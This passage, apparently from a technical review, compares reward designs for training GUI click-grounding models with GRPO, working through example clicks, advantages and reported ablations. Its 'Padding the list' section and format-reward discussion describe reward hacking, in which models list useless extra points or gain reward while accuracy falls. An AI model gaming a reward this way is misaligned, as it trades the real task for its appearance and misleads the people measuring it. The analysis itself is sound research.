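| Training | ScreenSpot (%) | ScreenSpot-v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian rewards only | 77.1 | 80.3 |
| With the bonus for scattered centres | 76.9 | 80.3 |
| With the bonus for differing boxes | 76.4 | 77.8 |
| With both bonuses | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| With both bonuses, without the KL penalty | 77.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that both parts of the bonus are important. Compared with the first row, neither part improves accuracy alone, but together they add 4.6 and 3.2 points. This is puzzling, and the paper does not explain why the parts should depend on each other so strongly. It reports that the bonus and the Gaussian rewards tended to move in opposite directions during the first 200 training steps, as one would expect, because accurate boxes for the same target are necessarily similar. The KL penalty seems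 to control this conflict, since nearly all the gain disappears without it.

### GUI-AC keeps the reward and changes the update

Lin and colleagues keep the two Gaussian rewards, the factor of 0.5, and the equal weights. They change how strongly GRPO responds to certain answers, depending on what they call grounding certainty, the share of a group's answers that earn at least 60% of the maximum reward (1.2 out of 2). Their printed objective has no bonus for scatter.

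Both changes grow as certainty falls. If an answer has a negative advantage but a higher probability than the group's average, its advantage is multiplied by up to 1.2, which punishes confident mistakes more. If an answer has a positive advantage but a lower probability than average, the upper clipping limit rises from 1.2 to as much as 1.8, so a single update can raise the probability of a rare good answer by more.

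Because certainty depends on the Gaussian total, it doesn't quite measure how often the model hits the target. On the example button, a box of the right size centred on the edge click earns 1.41 and counts as a success, although it misses. Boxes of that size centred up to almost 7 pixels above or below the button also count as successes. A box of the right size centred exactly on a corner earns 1.15 and counts as a failure, although most benchmarks that include the border would score it as a hit. Lin and colleagues also tried thresholds of 40% and 80%, and both gave slightly lower accuracy.

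Over three runs, GUI-AC averaged 85.2% on ScreenSpot-v2 after all three stages, compared with 83.5% for GUI-AiF. On ScreenSpot-Pro, after the high-resolution stage, GUI-AC scored 23.1%, GUI-AiF 19.0%, and ordinary GRPO with the Gaussian rewards 16.7%. GUI-AC's lead over ordinary GRPO is less certain than its lead over GUI-AiF, because the ordinary GRPO scores are identical to those in the earlier paper, which describes the desktop and web training data differently.

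## How the rewards score the same clicks

The example button runs from (400, 280) to (600, 320) on a 1000 by 1000 pixel screen. The values below come from putting the five example clicks into the published formulas and do not appear in any of the papers. The SE-GUI column uses the formula in the paper. The LPO column leaves out the entropy factor, and the Gaussian column leaves out the coverage reward because a click has no size.

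| Click | Point-in-box | SE-GUI | LPO | *UI-AGILE* | Gaussian point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (hit) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Corner (hit) | 1 | 1.79 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Edge (miss by 2 pixels) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Low (miss by 100 pixels) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.000000015 |
| Far (miss by hundreds of pixels) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0 | practically 0 |

The columns have different scales, but GRPO removes the scale. If the five clicks formed one group, they would have these advantages:

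| Click | Point-in-box | SE-GUI | LPO | *UI-AGILE* | Gaussian point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | +1.22 | +1.26 | +0.74 | +1.74 | +1.61 |
| Corner | +1.22 | +0.96 | +0.34 | +0.53 | +0.12 |
| Edge | −0.82 | −0.22 | +0.65 | −0.75 | +0.40 |
| Low | −0.82 | −0.52 | +0.24 | −0.75 | −1.06 |
| Far | −0.82 | −1.47 | −1.96 | −0.75 | −1.06 |

As intended, SE-GUI discourages the edge click much less than the far click. LPO even makes two misses more likely, including the one 100 pixels below the button, because the far click lowers the group's average so much that every other click scores above it.

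### When a miss outscores a hit

Three of the five rewards check whether the click is inside the box, and they score every hit above every miss. LPO and the Gaussian point reward don't check this, and both score the edge click, which misses the button, above the corner click, which hits it. Adding the coverage reward doesn't change this order. With predicted boxes of the right size, the edge click earns 1.41 in total and the corner click 1.26.

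Some misses outscore hits because the lines of equal reward don't match the button's rectangular shape. LPO's line through the button's four corners is a circle with a radius of 102 pixels and four times the button's area. Any miss inside that circle outscores a hit in a corner. For the Gaussian point reward, the line through the corners is an ellipse with 1.57 times the box's area, whatever the box's proportions. In *UI-AGILE*, it is a rectangle that coincides with the box's border.

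A long, thin target makes the mismatch worse for LPO. For a search field 600 pixels wide and 30 high, the circle through its corners covers almost 16 times the field's area.

| Click | Result | LPO | Gaussian point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels inside the right end | hit | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Just inside the bottom right corner | hit | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 20 pixels below the middle of the field | miss | 0.97 | 0.07 |
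| 50 pixels beyond the right end | miss | 0.65 | 0.51 |

LPO scores the click below the field higher than both hits, and would do so even if that click were 250 pixels below the field's bottom edge. The Gaussian reward scores this click correctly because its curve is as flat and wide as the field. It makes errors at the ends, where it scores a click 50 pixels beyond the field higher than one in the field's corner. Many search fields have a separate button there.

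These rankings affect training only when a group contains both a corner hit and a near miss. A model that already puts most of its clicks near the centre will rarely produce both in the same group. The combination is probably more common on wide fields and early in training.

Adding a bonus of 0.24 for hits to the Gaussian point reward would rank every hit above every miss. For any box, a hit in the exact corner scores 0.368 and a miss just outside the middle of an edge scores at most 0.607, so the bonus covers the gap. The reward could also keep the Gaussian but measure distance as *UI-AGILE* does, by the larger of the horizontal and vertical errors, each scaled to the box's dimensions. The resulting reward, exp(−½ · d_norm²), gives the corner click 0.64 and the edge click 0.55. It also ranks every hit above every miss, and it falls smoothly across the border.

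### How far away a miss can be and still teach

Tang and colleagues argue that the Gaussian reward guides the model even when its predictions are far from the target. The first table makes this doubtful for the point reward, which is 0.000000015 at the low click and about 10⁻¹³⁹ at the far click. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores the second value as zero.

Whether GRPO can still enlarge such tiny differences to full size depends on the constant that the training code adds to the standard deviation. TRL is Hugging Face's widely used library for training language models. Its documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, gives the formula without a constant, but the code of version 0.18.0, as reproduced in NVIDIA's *DLER GDPO*, adds 0.0001. *R1-Video-fixbug* (Hui-design, 2025), a corrected trainer for vision-language models that derives from TRL, also adds 0.0001. VLM-R1, the framework Tang and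 colleagues used, probably has the same constant. The pseudocode of Swift, another training framework, adds only 0.00000001.

The next table shows how this affects a group of eight misses below the example button. The nearest click is 20 pixels above the other seven. Without a constant, it would have an advantage of +2.65 in every row.

| Nearest click, in pixels from the button's centre | Its Gaussian point reward | Its advantage, constant 0.0001 | Its advantage, constant 0.00000001 |
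|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.011 | +2.57 | +2.65 |
| 80 | 0.0003 | +1.38 | +2.65 |
| 100 | 0.000004 | +0.03 | +2.62 |
| 120 | 0.000000015 | +0.0001 | +0.89 |

With TRL's constant, the signal from the point reward falls to half strength at four standard deviations from the centre and is nearly gone at five. Four standard deviations are twice the element's height or width, so for an icon of 16 by 16 pixels the signal is halved about 32 pixels from the centre. That distance is less than 1% of the width of a 3,840-pixel-wide display.

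The distance rewards do much better at singling out the nearest click. In the last row's group, that click has an advantage of +2.63 under SE-GUI's printed formula, +2.54 under the formula in its code, and +2.61 under LPO. The point-in-box reward and *UI-AGILE* give all eight clicks the same score. LPO can't rank clicks more than 1,000 units from the target, because it gives them all 0. If the units are pixels, a large display has room for many such clicks.

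Part of the claim by Tang and colleagues holds for the coverage reward. Its curve is twice as wide, so with boxes of the right size it falls to half strength about 160 pixels from the button's centre and 64 pixels from the small icon's centre.

Someone watching the training statistics might not notice the loss. TRL logs the share of groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation, which excludes the group in the third row even though its largest advantage is about a hundredth of the usual size.

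Hugging Face also offers settings that weaken dense rewards more generally. One turns off the division. Another divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which includes many prompts, and the documentation cites research that found this more robust. With SE-GUI's reward, hits and misses in a batch differ by about 1, so the batch's standard deviation might be around 0.5. The nearest click in the group at 120 pixels would then have an advantage of about 0.07 instead of 2.63.

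### Two buttons that fit the instruction

This example compares the rewards when a model is uncertain which of two buttons is the target. Each button is 200 by 40 pixels, both are at the same height, and they are equally likely to be the target. In the first case, the buttons are centred at x = 300 and x = 700. In the second, there is a 10-pixel gap between them, so their centres are 210 pixels apart. The table gives the average reward for aiming at the centre of one button and for aiming midway between the two, which hits neither.

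| Reward | Far apart: one button | Far apart: midway | Neighbours: one button | Neighbours: midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-in-box | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| SE-GUI | 1.18 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| LPO | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| *UI-AGILE* | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gaussian point | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian point + coverage, right box size | 1.07 | 0.74 | 1.34 | 1.45 |

In both cases, LPO gives the same average reward anywhere on the line between the two buttons. Its reward falls by the same amount with each pixel of distance, so moving the click along that line gains as much on one button as it loses on the other.

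When two equal Gaussian rewards are added, the highest-scoring click depends on the distance between their centres. Each bell curve is rounded like a dome near its peak, so a small step away lowers the reward only slightly. Beyond one standard deviation, the curve starts to flatten into a tail. The sum has a single peak halfway between the centres if they are at most two standard deviations apart, and two peaks if they are further apart.

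Tang and colleagues set the standard deviation to half the element's size, so the centres of two equal elements that touch are exactly two standard deviations apart. The average point reward is then highest on their shared border. If there is any gap between them, the best place to aim is inside one of the buttons. For the neighbours in the table, that place is 48 pixels inside the near edge, where the average reward is 0.580, compared with 0.576 midway between the buttons. The point reward alone therefore does little harm here.

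The coverage reward has a larger effect because its curves are twice as wide. For boxes of the right size, the sum of the two Gaussian rewards is highest when the click lands in the gap, midway between the buttons, until the gap reaches about 13% of their width. That is 26 pixels for these buttons, more than many dialogs leave between "OK" and "Cancel".

A wider curve would extend the problem to elements that are farther apart. In the variant with standard deviations of twice the element's width and height, even the point reward's curves merge when the centres of two equal elements are up to four widths apart, which includes many pairs of icons on a toolbar. This variant lost little accuracy in the published test, so evenly balanced choices of this kind may be rare in practice.

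If the model gives one of the two neighbours a 60% chance of being the target, instead of 50%, the best aim under the combined Gaussian reward is about 60 pixels inside that button. The reward therefore encourages clicking the gap only when two similar elements are close together and the model has almost no idea which one is right.

The averages in the table make SE-GUI's bonus for a hit look more protective than it is under GRPO. If all eight clicks land on the left button, either all of them get the bonus or none do, so it cancels. The distance term then draws the clicks towards the left button's centre when that button is the target, and towards the gap when the right button is. Dividing by the standard deviation gives these two pulls about equal strength, however large the bonus is. The bonus has its full effect only when a group contains both hits and misses.

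### What the theory of reward shaping allows

Reward shaping, an older idea in reinforcement learning, means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. These rewards can backfire. In a well-known case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in loops instead, repeatedly collecting the reward for progress.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s of the task a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

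F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A loop now earns nothing, because the agent pays back on the way out what it gained on the way in. Over a whole attempt, all the potentials in the middle cancel, and the potential of the finished state is zero by convention. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which no action can change. The behaviour that was best without the extra reward is therefore still best with it.

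Clicking once on a screenshot is a one-step task that starts with the screenshot and its instruction and ends with the click. The only extra reward that potential-based shaping allows is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for all eight sampled clicks. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean reward, so the shaping cannot favor a near miss over a far one.

A designer could give each click position its own potential at the end, but then no later step would subtract the added reward, and the guarantee would be lost. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes direct shaping, which uses the potential itself as the reward, from potential-based shaping, which rewards improvements in the potential. The dense rewards for clicks are all direct shaping, so each of them changes the model's objective.

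Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse. Unless one knows more about the task, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it by a positive factor, may make worse behaviour score highest. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes that keep the same set of best policies. For a single click on a known target, this means that the same clicks must earn the highest reward before and after the change. Replacing the point-in-box reward with a dense one fails this condition, because the point-in-box reward gives its maximum anywhere on the button, while the dense rewards give theirs only at the exact centre.

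This failure is harmless if the model knows which element is meant and can click precisely, because a click at the centre is a hit. It is also mostly harmless if the model's clicks scatter evenly around the point it aims at, because aiming at the centre then gives both the best chance of a hit and the highest dense reward.

Doubt about the target is more dangerous, as the two neighbouring buttons show. Even a reward that ranks every hit above every miss can favour the click that hits less often. For example, a wide row in a list might have an icon near its right end, 95% of the way from the row's centre to its edge, and the instruction might mean the row 80% of the time and the icon 20%. A click on the icon is inside both boxes, so it always hits, while a click on the row's centre hits only 80% of the time. *UI-AGILE* gives the icon click an average reward of 1.22 and the centre click 1.60,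 because its reward for being central is almost as large as its reward for hitting.

The size of the dense term limits how far it can lower the hit rate. If a hit is worth 1 and the dense term adds between 0 and λ, the policy with the highest average reward has a hit rate at most λ below the best achievable one, because the dense term can't make up for a larger loss of hits. With λ = 0.05, the loss is at most 5 percentage points. The overlap and edge terms in GUI-G1 add up to 0.375, so the limit is much looser, and in SE-GUI λ is 1, so there is no limit.

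This limit holds for the average reward, but not after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In groups where all the clicks hit or all miss, that division restores even a term with a weight of 0.05 to full strength. A small weight is a more reliable safeguard in algorithms that only subtract the mean, as in GUI-C².

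## Format rewards and answers with several points

The model writes its click as text, and a program has to find the coordinates before any reward can score them. If the model describes the button in words or leaves out a bracket, the program may fail to find them. Many groups therefore add a format reward, which gives points for output in the required form, whatever its content.

In the MAI-UI report, Zhou and colleagues check that the reasoning and the final answer are each inside the correct tags (labels that mark the start and end of a part of the text), and that a program can extract the coordinates. *GUI-Shift* (2025) requires tags around both parts when its prompt asks for reasoning, and only around the answer when it doesn't.

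A hit reward already encourages correct formatting to some extent, because an answer without readable coordinates can't hit anything. Zhao and colleagues use no other reward. A separate format reward makes a difference when the coordinates are readable but a tag is missing, or when no answer in the group hits.

### Rewarding a wrong click for its form

Suppose all eight answers miss, but six have the right format. With one point for format, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The six well-formed answers get an advantage of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73. GRPO gives one advantage to the whole answer, so the update makes the six wrong clicks more likely along with their tags. Without the format reward, this group would have no effect.

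A format reward can reinforce a wrong click because the answer is well formed. If an answer's format is unrelated to where it clicks, this only adds noise to the coordinates. The model samples its most likely wrong click more often, so updates reinforce that click more often. But the click loses probability each time an update reinforces a different one, and over many groups the two effects cancel on average.

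The danger is greater if careless answers are often better formed. For example, a model that reasons at length might run out of tokens before it closes its answer, while one that always clicks the middle of the screen never does. The format reward would then favour clicking the middle of the screen for every target the model can't yet hit.

The problem also fades as the model learns the format. If each answer is well formed with a probability of 0.9, 57% of all-miss groups contain both well-formed and malformed answers, compared with 8% at a probability of 0.99.

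### How much weight the format should get

The weight of the format reward matters in groups that contain hits. Suppose two answers hit, four miss but are correctly formatted, and two are malformed. The reward is 1 for a hit and w for correct formatting.

| Format weight w | Advantage of a hit | Well-formed miss | Malformed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.25 | +1.69 | −0.39 | −0.91 |
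| 1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 2 | +1.15 | +0.23 | −1.61 |

A correctly formatted answer that misses the target gets a positive advantage whenever w, the format reward divided by the hit reward, times the share of malformed answers exceeds the share of hits. In GUI-R1, w is 0.25, and in UI-R1 it is 1. *HalluClear* (2026), which trains agents to follow a fixed reasoning scheme, gives up to two points for format, one for the structure and one for the logical order. It also gives one point for the right type of action and a further reward for the action's details.

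Li and colleagues keep the format weight at 0.1 so that format doesn't dominate accuracy. When every answer in a group misses, the small weight limits the effect of format only because their algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without their distance and overlap terms, the six well-formed misses would get an advantage of +0.025 and the two malformed ones −0.075. Standard GRPO, which does divide by the standard deviation, would give them +0.58 and −1.73 at almost any weight.

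Multiplying the two rewards avoids this because every miss then scores zero, but a model that rarely produces the right format gets little help in learning it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on training runs outside GUI grounding, similarly recommends making the other parts of a reward depend on correctness once a model exploits them. In one failure it describes, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

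In mathematics training, *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that simply adding a format reward often worked best, and that a more elaborate rule could make training collapse early. That rule allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final answer and was meant to stop the model from rambling.

### Little measured effect, and no documented gaming

*GuirlVG* starts from a strict format reward, which gives 1 if the response contains a reasoning block followed by an answer block, and 0 otherwise. The pattern in its pseudocode accepts any text between the tags, including none, so a response with an empty reasoning block can still score 1.

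The paper's softer version gives partial credit. Each reasoning tag is worth 1/4, each answer tag 1/6, and the right number of coordinates another 1/6. An answer with all four tags earns 0.83 even if it gives no coordinates to click. The softer version also drops the requirement to write the coordinates in JSON, a standard data format, and reads whatever numbers it finds.

*GuirlVG* reports that these changes together raised accuracy on ScreenSpot from 79.2% to 79.9%, a gain of about nine instructions out of 1,272. The paper reports no repeated runs, and the gain is too small to establish its conclusion that looser rewards make training more stable. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of partial credit from the effects of looser parsing and the new prompt. Both versions scored below the 82.6% that the same model reached with supervised fine-tuning.

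*GUI-G²* tested adding a format reward to its Gaussian rewards. The format reward gave one point for exactly four numbers in square brackets. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 was 93.2% with it and 93.3% without it, a difference of about one instruction. This is probably because the model's answers are short and almost always well formed, so the format reward cancels out in nearly every group.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) compares training on mathematics with a reward for format alone and with a reward for correct answers. For about the first 15 steps, the model improved as much with either reward. After that, the model trained on format alone barely improved, even beyond 100 steps, because it had already learned to present its answers properly and had little more to gain from the reward.

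There seems to be no documented case of a grounding model earning format points with empty reasoning tags or careless coordinates, so the argument against format rewards in grounding rests on the arithmetic above. *BTL-UI* (2025) warns of reward hacking in GUI agents, but its concern is separate points for the type of action and for its details. A point for choosing "click" can reinforce a wrong click, just as a format point can. *BTL-UI* therefore gives its action reward only if the type and the details are both correct, and its format reward checks the content as well as the template.

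### A KL penalty that grows with the reward

*GuirlVG* also changes the KL penalty, whose strength β is usually fixed. The Adversarial KL Factor multiplies β by the answer's reward divided by the maximum reward, which is 2 here (1 for format and 1 for a hit). A well-formed hit gets the full penalty, a well-formed miss gets half, and an answer with no reward gets none. According to the paper, high-reward answers are the most likely to cause over-optimisation, in which the model keeps gaining reward while its real performance suffers.

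| β | Adversarial KL Factor | Accuracy on ScreenSpot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | no | 83.4 |
| 0.0001 | no | 85.6 |
| 0 | no | 84.7 |
| 0.0001 | yes | 87.4 |
| 0.000001 | yes | 77.5 |

At β = 0.0001, the factor raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Because the factor can't exceed 1, it can only weaken the penalty set by β, which it does for answers with lower rewards. A fair test would compare it with a fixed β slightly below 0.0001, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

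The other rows show no sign of over-optimisation either. Removing the penalty lowered the score by only 0.9 points compared with the best fixed β, and the strongest penalty gave a lower score than none. All five scores come from step 500, so they can't show whether accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. It is also unclear what the model could over-optimise, since half of the reward is the benchmark's own test, though the model could still overfit the training screens or put too much weight on format.

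The last row suggests that chance plays a large part. A β of 0.000001 is practically no penalty, so that run should have scored about as well as the one with β = 0, but it scored 7.2 points lower. *GuirlVG* attributes this to β being too small, which doesn't explain why zero worked better. In another test, raising the group size from six to eight lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 83.9%. With swings of this size, the 1.8 points could easily come from tuning or luck. The first version of *GuirlVG* also lists the use of one base model in all its experiments as a limitation.

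### Listing several points

The pseudocode for the soft format reward requires exactly two numbers in the answer, which means one point. If the program instead accepted any number of points and rewarded the answer when any of them hit, the model could earn the reward by covering the screen with points. On the example screen, a grid of 125 points, spaced 200 pixels apart horizontally and 40 vertically, would always hit a button of 200 by 40 pixels.

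*InfiGUI-G1* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model list several points, but discounts the reward for each extra one, to help a model that is confidently wrong. In the paper's example, a model told to search for an object using the camera keeps clicking the ordinary camera icon. It hardly ever tries Google Lens, so it never earns the reward that would correct it. If it has to name alternatives, it may list the right icon.

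For an answer with N points, of which the k-th is the first to hit, the reward is

r = 1/√(N · k) for a hit, and r = −1/N if every point misses.

The formula divides +1 for success or −1 for failure by the geometric mean of the number of points proposed and the number that someone would have to check, taking them in order. If any three points lie almost on a straight line, the reward is −1, even if one of them hits. A correctly formatted answer earns 1 more.

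| Answer | Reward without the format point |
|---|---|
| One point, a hit | 1 |
| Two points, the first hits | 0.71 |
| Two points, only the second hits | 0.50 |
| Four points, only the fourth hits | 0.25 |
| Four points, all miss | −0.25 |
| Two points, both miss | −0.50 |
| One point, a miss | −1 |
| Three or more points, three of them in a line | −1 |

This reward handles two similar buttons better than the distance rewards do. If the left button has a 60% chance of being the target and the right one has a 40% chance, clicking only the left one earns 0.20 on average. Listing left then right earns 0.62, and the reverse order earns 0.58. The model therefore earns more by naming both buttons, likelier one first, and has no incentive to aim at the gap between them.

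It also changes the effect of the format point. A well-formed answer with one point that misses gets 1 − 1 = 0 in total, the same as a malformed answer, while a well-formed answer with four points that all miss gets 0.75. If every answer in a group misses, the one that lists the most points therefore scores highest, provided that no three of its points lie on a straight line.

### Padding the list

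Because a miss costs less in a long list, the model can gain by adding points that never hit. If the first point hits with probability p and the others are useless, the average reward is

p/√N − (1 − p)/N.

At p = 0.4, the average reward is −0.20 for one point, −0.02 for two and +0.05 for four, and it peaks at +0.07 for nine. Adding a useless second point raises it whenever p is below about 0.63. Liu and colleagues train with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so these averages are a good guide to what training reinforces.

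This exploit appears in their experiments when they remove the penalty for points in a line. The table gives results on ScreenSpot-Pro for the 3B and 7B models. Accuracy counts only the first point, as the benchmark requires. The next column counts an answer as successful if any of its points hits the target.

| Reward | Accuracy, 3B / 7B (%) | Any point hits, 3B / 7B (%) | Points per answer, 3B / 7B |
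|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 45.2 / 51.9 | 52.0 / 58.0 | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| Single point only | 40.4 / 46.5 | – | 1 / 1 |
| Several points, naive reward | 38.4 / 41.4 | 42.1 / 45.5 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
| Without the rank k | 38.1 / 44.0 | 47.6 / 50.5 | 2.5 / 1.9 |
| Without the penalty for lines | 35.3 / 37.0 | 44.1 / 43.8 | 6.6 / 8.2 |

Without the penalty, the 7B model lists about eight points, but the extra ones are mostly padding. Even when a hit by any of the points counts, the model hits less often than the one trained to give a single point. Liu and colleagues document this as a case of reward hacking in GUI grounding.

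The penalty for points in a line is crude, because buttons on real screens are usually arranged in rows and columns. A model that lists three plausible icons on the same toolbar earns −1 even when one is correct. Two points can never trigger the penalty, which may be why the trained models average about two points on ScreenSpot-Pro.

Liu and colleagues see the number of points as a sign that the model explores more on harder tasks. The 7B model lists 1.4 points on average on ScreenSpot-v2 and 2.1 on UI-Vision, a much harder desktop benchmark. But the formula also rewards a useless second point when the model is unsure, so the longer lists may partly be padding. The 3B model lists about two points on both benchmarks, although its accuracy is 91.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 22.0% on UI-Vision.

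The full reward still improved first-click accuracy by about 5 percentage points for both models in this comparison. The relative gain was largest on targets that the untrained model had missed in all 16 attempts, where the 7B model scored 17.4%, compared with 10.8% after training with single points. The candidates in a list are also more varied than repeated guesses. One list of about two points found the target 58.0% of the time, while four separate attempts by the 7B model trained on single points found it 52.1% of the time.

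## Clicks that are right but fall outside the annotated box

All the rewards described so far measure a click against one annotated box. But web pages often let users do the same thing in several places. A shop may link to a product from both its picture and its name, and clicking a checkbox's label usually has the same effect as clicking the checkbox. *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on small grounding models, acknowledges that training and testing accept only the box supplied with the example, even when an instruction has several plausible targets.

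In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan and colleagues measured how often this rule rejects clicks that work. They also tested whether a reward that accepts these clicks trains a better model.

### Judging a click by what it does

Under their definition, a click is correct if it has the same outcome as clicking the target. The target's outcome is the most common outcome of clicks inside its box, ignoring clicks that do nothing. This means a click can be correct even if it lands outside the box, and clicking a dead area inside the box can be wrong.

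A program called the probe finds these outcomes by clicking on live pages in a real browser. It records the page before and after each click and logs the first of these effects that applies: opening another page, opening a new window, sending data to the server, showing a dialog, or changing the visible page. The probe blocks the resulting page loads and data submissions, so the server's data never changes and every click starts from the same state.

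Yuan and colleagues ran the probe on Gitea, a site for hosting code, and on a shop built with the Oscar software. It made about 1,000 clicks per page on Gitea and 700 on Oscar. The annotated box did not match the click outcomes for 17.7% of working targets on Gitea and 31.2% on Oscar, mostly because another element did the same thing as the target.

They checked 30 of the Gitea disagreements by hand and confirmed 28. In one of the other two, the "Delete" links for three different labels opened the same confirmation dialog, so the probe treated them as equivalent. Training on that mistake would reward the model for deleting the wrong label.

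### How many rejected clicks were right

The next step was to execute the clicks of three strong grounding models, on 3,586 items from Gitea and 1,147 from Oscar.

| Site | Model | Accuracy by box (%) | Accuracy by outcome (%) | Rejected clicks that worked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3 | 84.3 | 20.5 |
| Gitea | GTA1-7B | 81.1 | 83.2 | 19.9 |
| Gitea | Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7 | 81.9 | 17.6 |
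| Oscar | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 91.3 | 93.0 | 34.0 |
| Oscar | GTA1-7B | 90.1 | 92.6 | 38.1 |
| Oscar | Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3 | 92.3 | 29.7 |

About one in five clicks outside the box worked on Gitea, and about one in three on Oscar. On Gitea, 130 of UI-Venus's clicks outside the box worked, which is 3.6% of all items, but scoring clicks by their outcome raised its accuracy by only 2.0 points. The other 1.6 points were lost because some clicks inside the box didn't reproduce the recorded outcome. The same happened to 1.9% of clicks at the exact centre of the box, so much of this loss is probably measurement error, and the true gain in accuracy may be larger.

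Ambiguous instructions explain only part of the effect. The original instructions had the form "Click the link" followed by the link's text, which fits every copy of a link. Yuan and colleagues had a language model rewrite them as ordinary tasks, such as going to a certain settings page. With the new wording, 14.3% of rejected clicks on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar still worked.

ScreenSpot-v2 consists of screenshots, so nobody can execute clicks on it. Yuan and colleagues judged a sample of 360 rejected clicks from 11 models by eye, without knowing which model had made each click. Two independent reviewers checked 60 of them and largely agreed with the original judgments.

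| Screenshots | Rejected clicks judged correct (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 14.4 | 9.5–21.2 |
| Mobile | 1.0 | 0.2–5.6 |
| Desktop | 0.9 | 0.2–5.2 |
| All | 6.4 | 4.3–9.5 |

Equivalent clicks made up 20.6% of errors for the three strong models and 2.9% for cases that involved only 3B models. Weak models make more real mistakes, so equivalent clicks are a smaller part of their errors. Counting equivalent clicks as correct would raise ScreenSpot-v2 scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the model.

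Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConClick*, found a similar figure by another method. For 500 clicks that the annotation marked as being on the wrong element, they asked Gemini 3.5 Flash whether the clicked element or the annotated one fitted the instruction. It chose only the annotated one in 94% of cases. Valid alternatives make up at most the remaining 6%, which also includes annotation errors and cases where neither element fitted. The two samples differ too much for a close comparison, but both suggest that most rejected clicks are real errors. A reward that accepted every plausible-looking alternative would therefore do more harm than good.

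### Training with credit for equivalent elements

For the training experiment, Yuan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1,589 items from Gitea, of which 313 had at least one equivalent element. They trained one version with the box reward, which was the usual point-in-box reward, and another with the outcome reward, which also gave 1 for a click inside the box of any equivalent element the probe had found. A third version used the box reward with the training method from GUI-Libra. They trained each version three times with different random seeds.

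The table gives the average accuracy in percent. The Gitea pages had layouts that the model hadn't seen in training. Mind2Web is a collection of recorded tasks on real websites.

| Training | Gitea, by outcome | Oscar, by outcome | ScreenSpot-v2, by box | Mind2Web, by box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 91.0 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Box reward | 85.2 | 89.6 | 80.5 | 86.5 |
| Outcome reward | 85.0 | 89.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
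| GUI-Libra | 84.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 | 86.7 |

The box and outcome rewards differ by less than a quarter of a point on every test. Two of the tests were unlikely to show a benefit from the outcome reward, because they score by box and count a click outside it as a miss even if it has the same effect as a click inside. The Gitea and Oscar results are more informative.

Yuan and colleagues explain that the model had almost nothing left to learn about duplicates. On 96 of the Gitea test items, the instruction matched several elements with the same outcome. The untrained model already reached that outcome on 92% of these items, and every trained model, including those trained with the box reward, reached it on all 96, although the trained models clicked the annotated element only 27–29% of the time. Yuan and colleagues describe the box reward on such items as label noise that averages out.

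This can happen in GRPO when, for example, three of eight clicks land on the annotated copy of a link, three on the other copy, and two on a wrong element.

| Reward | Annotated copy | Other copy | Wrong element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Outcome | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

If each copy is equally likely to be the annotated one, a click on either copy has an average advantage of +0.26 under the box reward, while a click on the wrong element always has an advantage of −0.77. Both rewards therefore push the model in the same direction, but the box reward pushes only 45% as strongly.

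Yuan and colleagues note that they trained only a 3B model, for about 400 updates, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A larger model or longer training might benefit more from the extra credit. They conclude that benchmarks should credit equivalent clicks, but that the value of doing so in the reward is still unproven.

### How much scores vary by chance

Changing only the random seed moved ScreenSpot-v2 accuracy by up to 1.3 points with the box reward and up to 2.6 with the outcome reward. The outcome reward was significantly better than the box reward with one seed (p = 0.03) and significantly worse with another (p = 0.02), so a comparison using a single seed could have favored either reward.

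The choice of test items adds more uncertainty. On ScreenSpot-v2, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between two 7–8B models extends about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate.

Yuan and colleagues also collected 29 recent papers that report ScreenSpot-v2 scores. The median gap between a new model and the strongest earlier model of the same size was 1.15 points, and none of the papers reported how much its scores varied between training runs. A one-point lead from a single run is therefore weak evidence of improvement, even when a paper credits it to a new reward.

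Repeated runs and larger test sets reduce this kind of noise, but they don't correct for equivalent clicks that the benchmark counts as misses.

### GUI-Libra's partly verifiable reward

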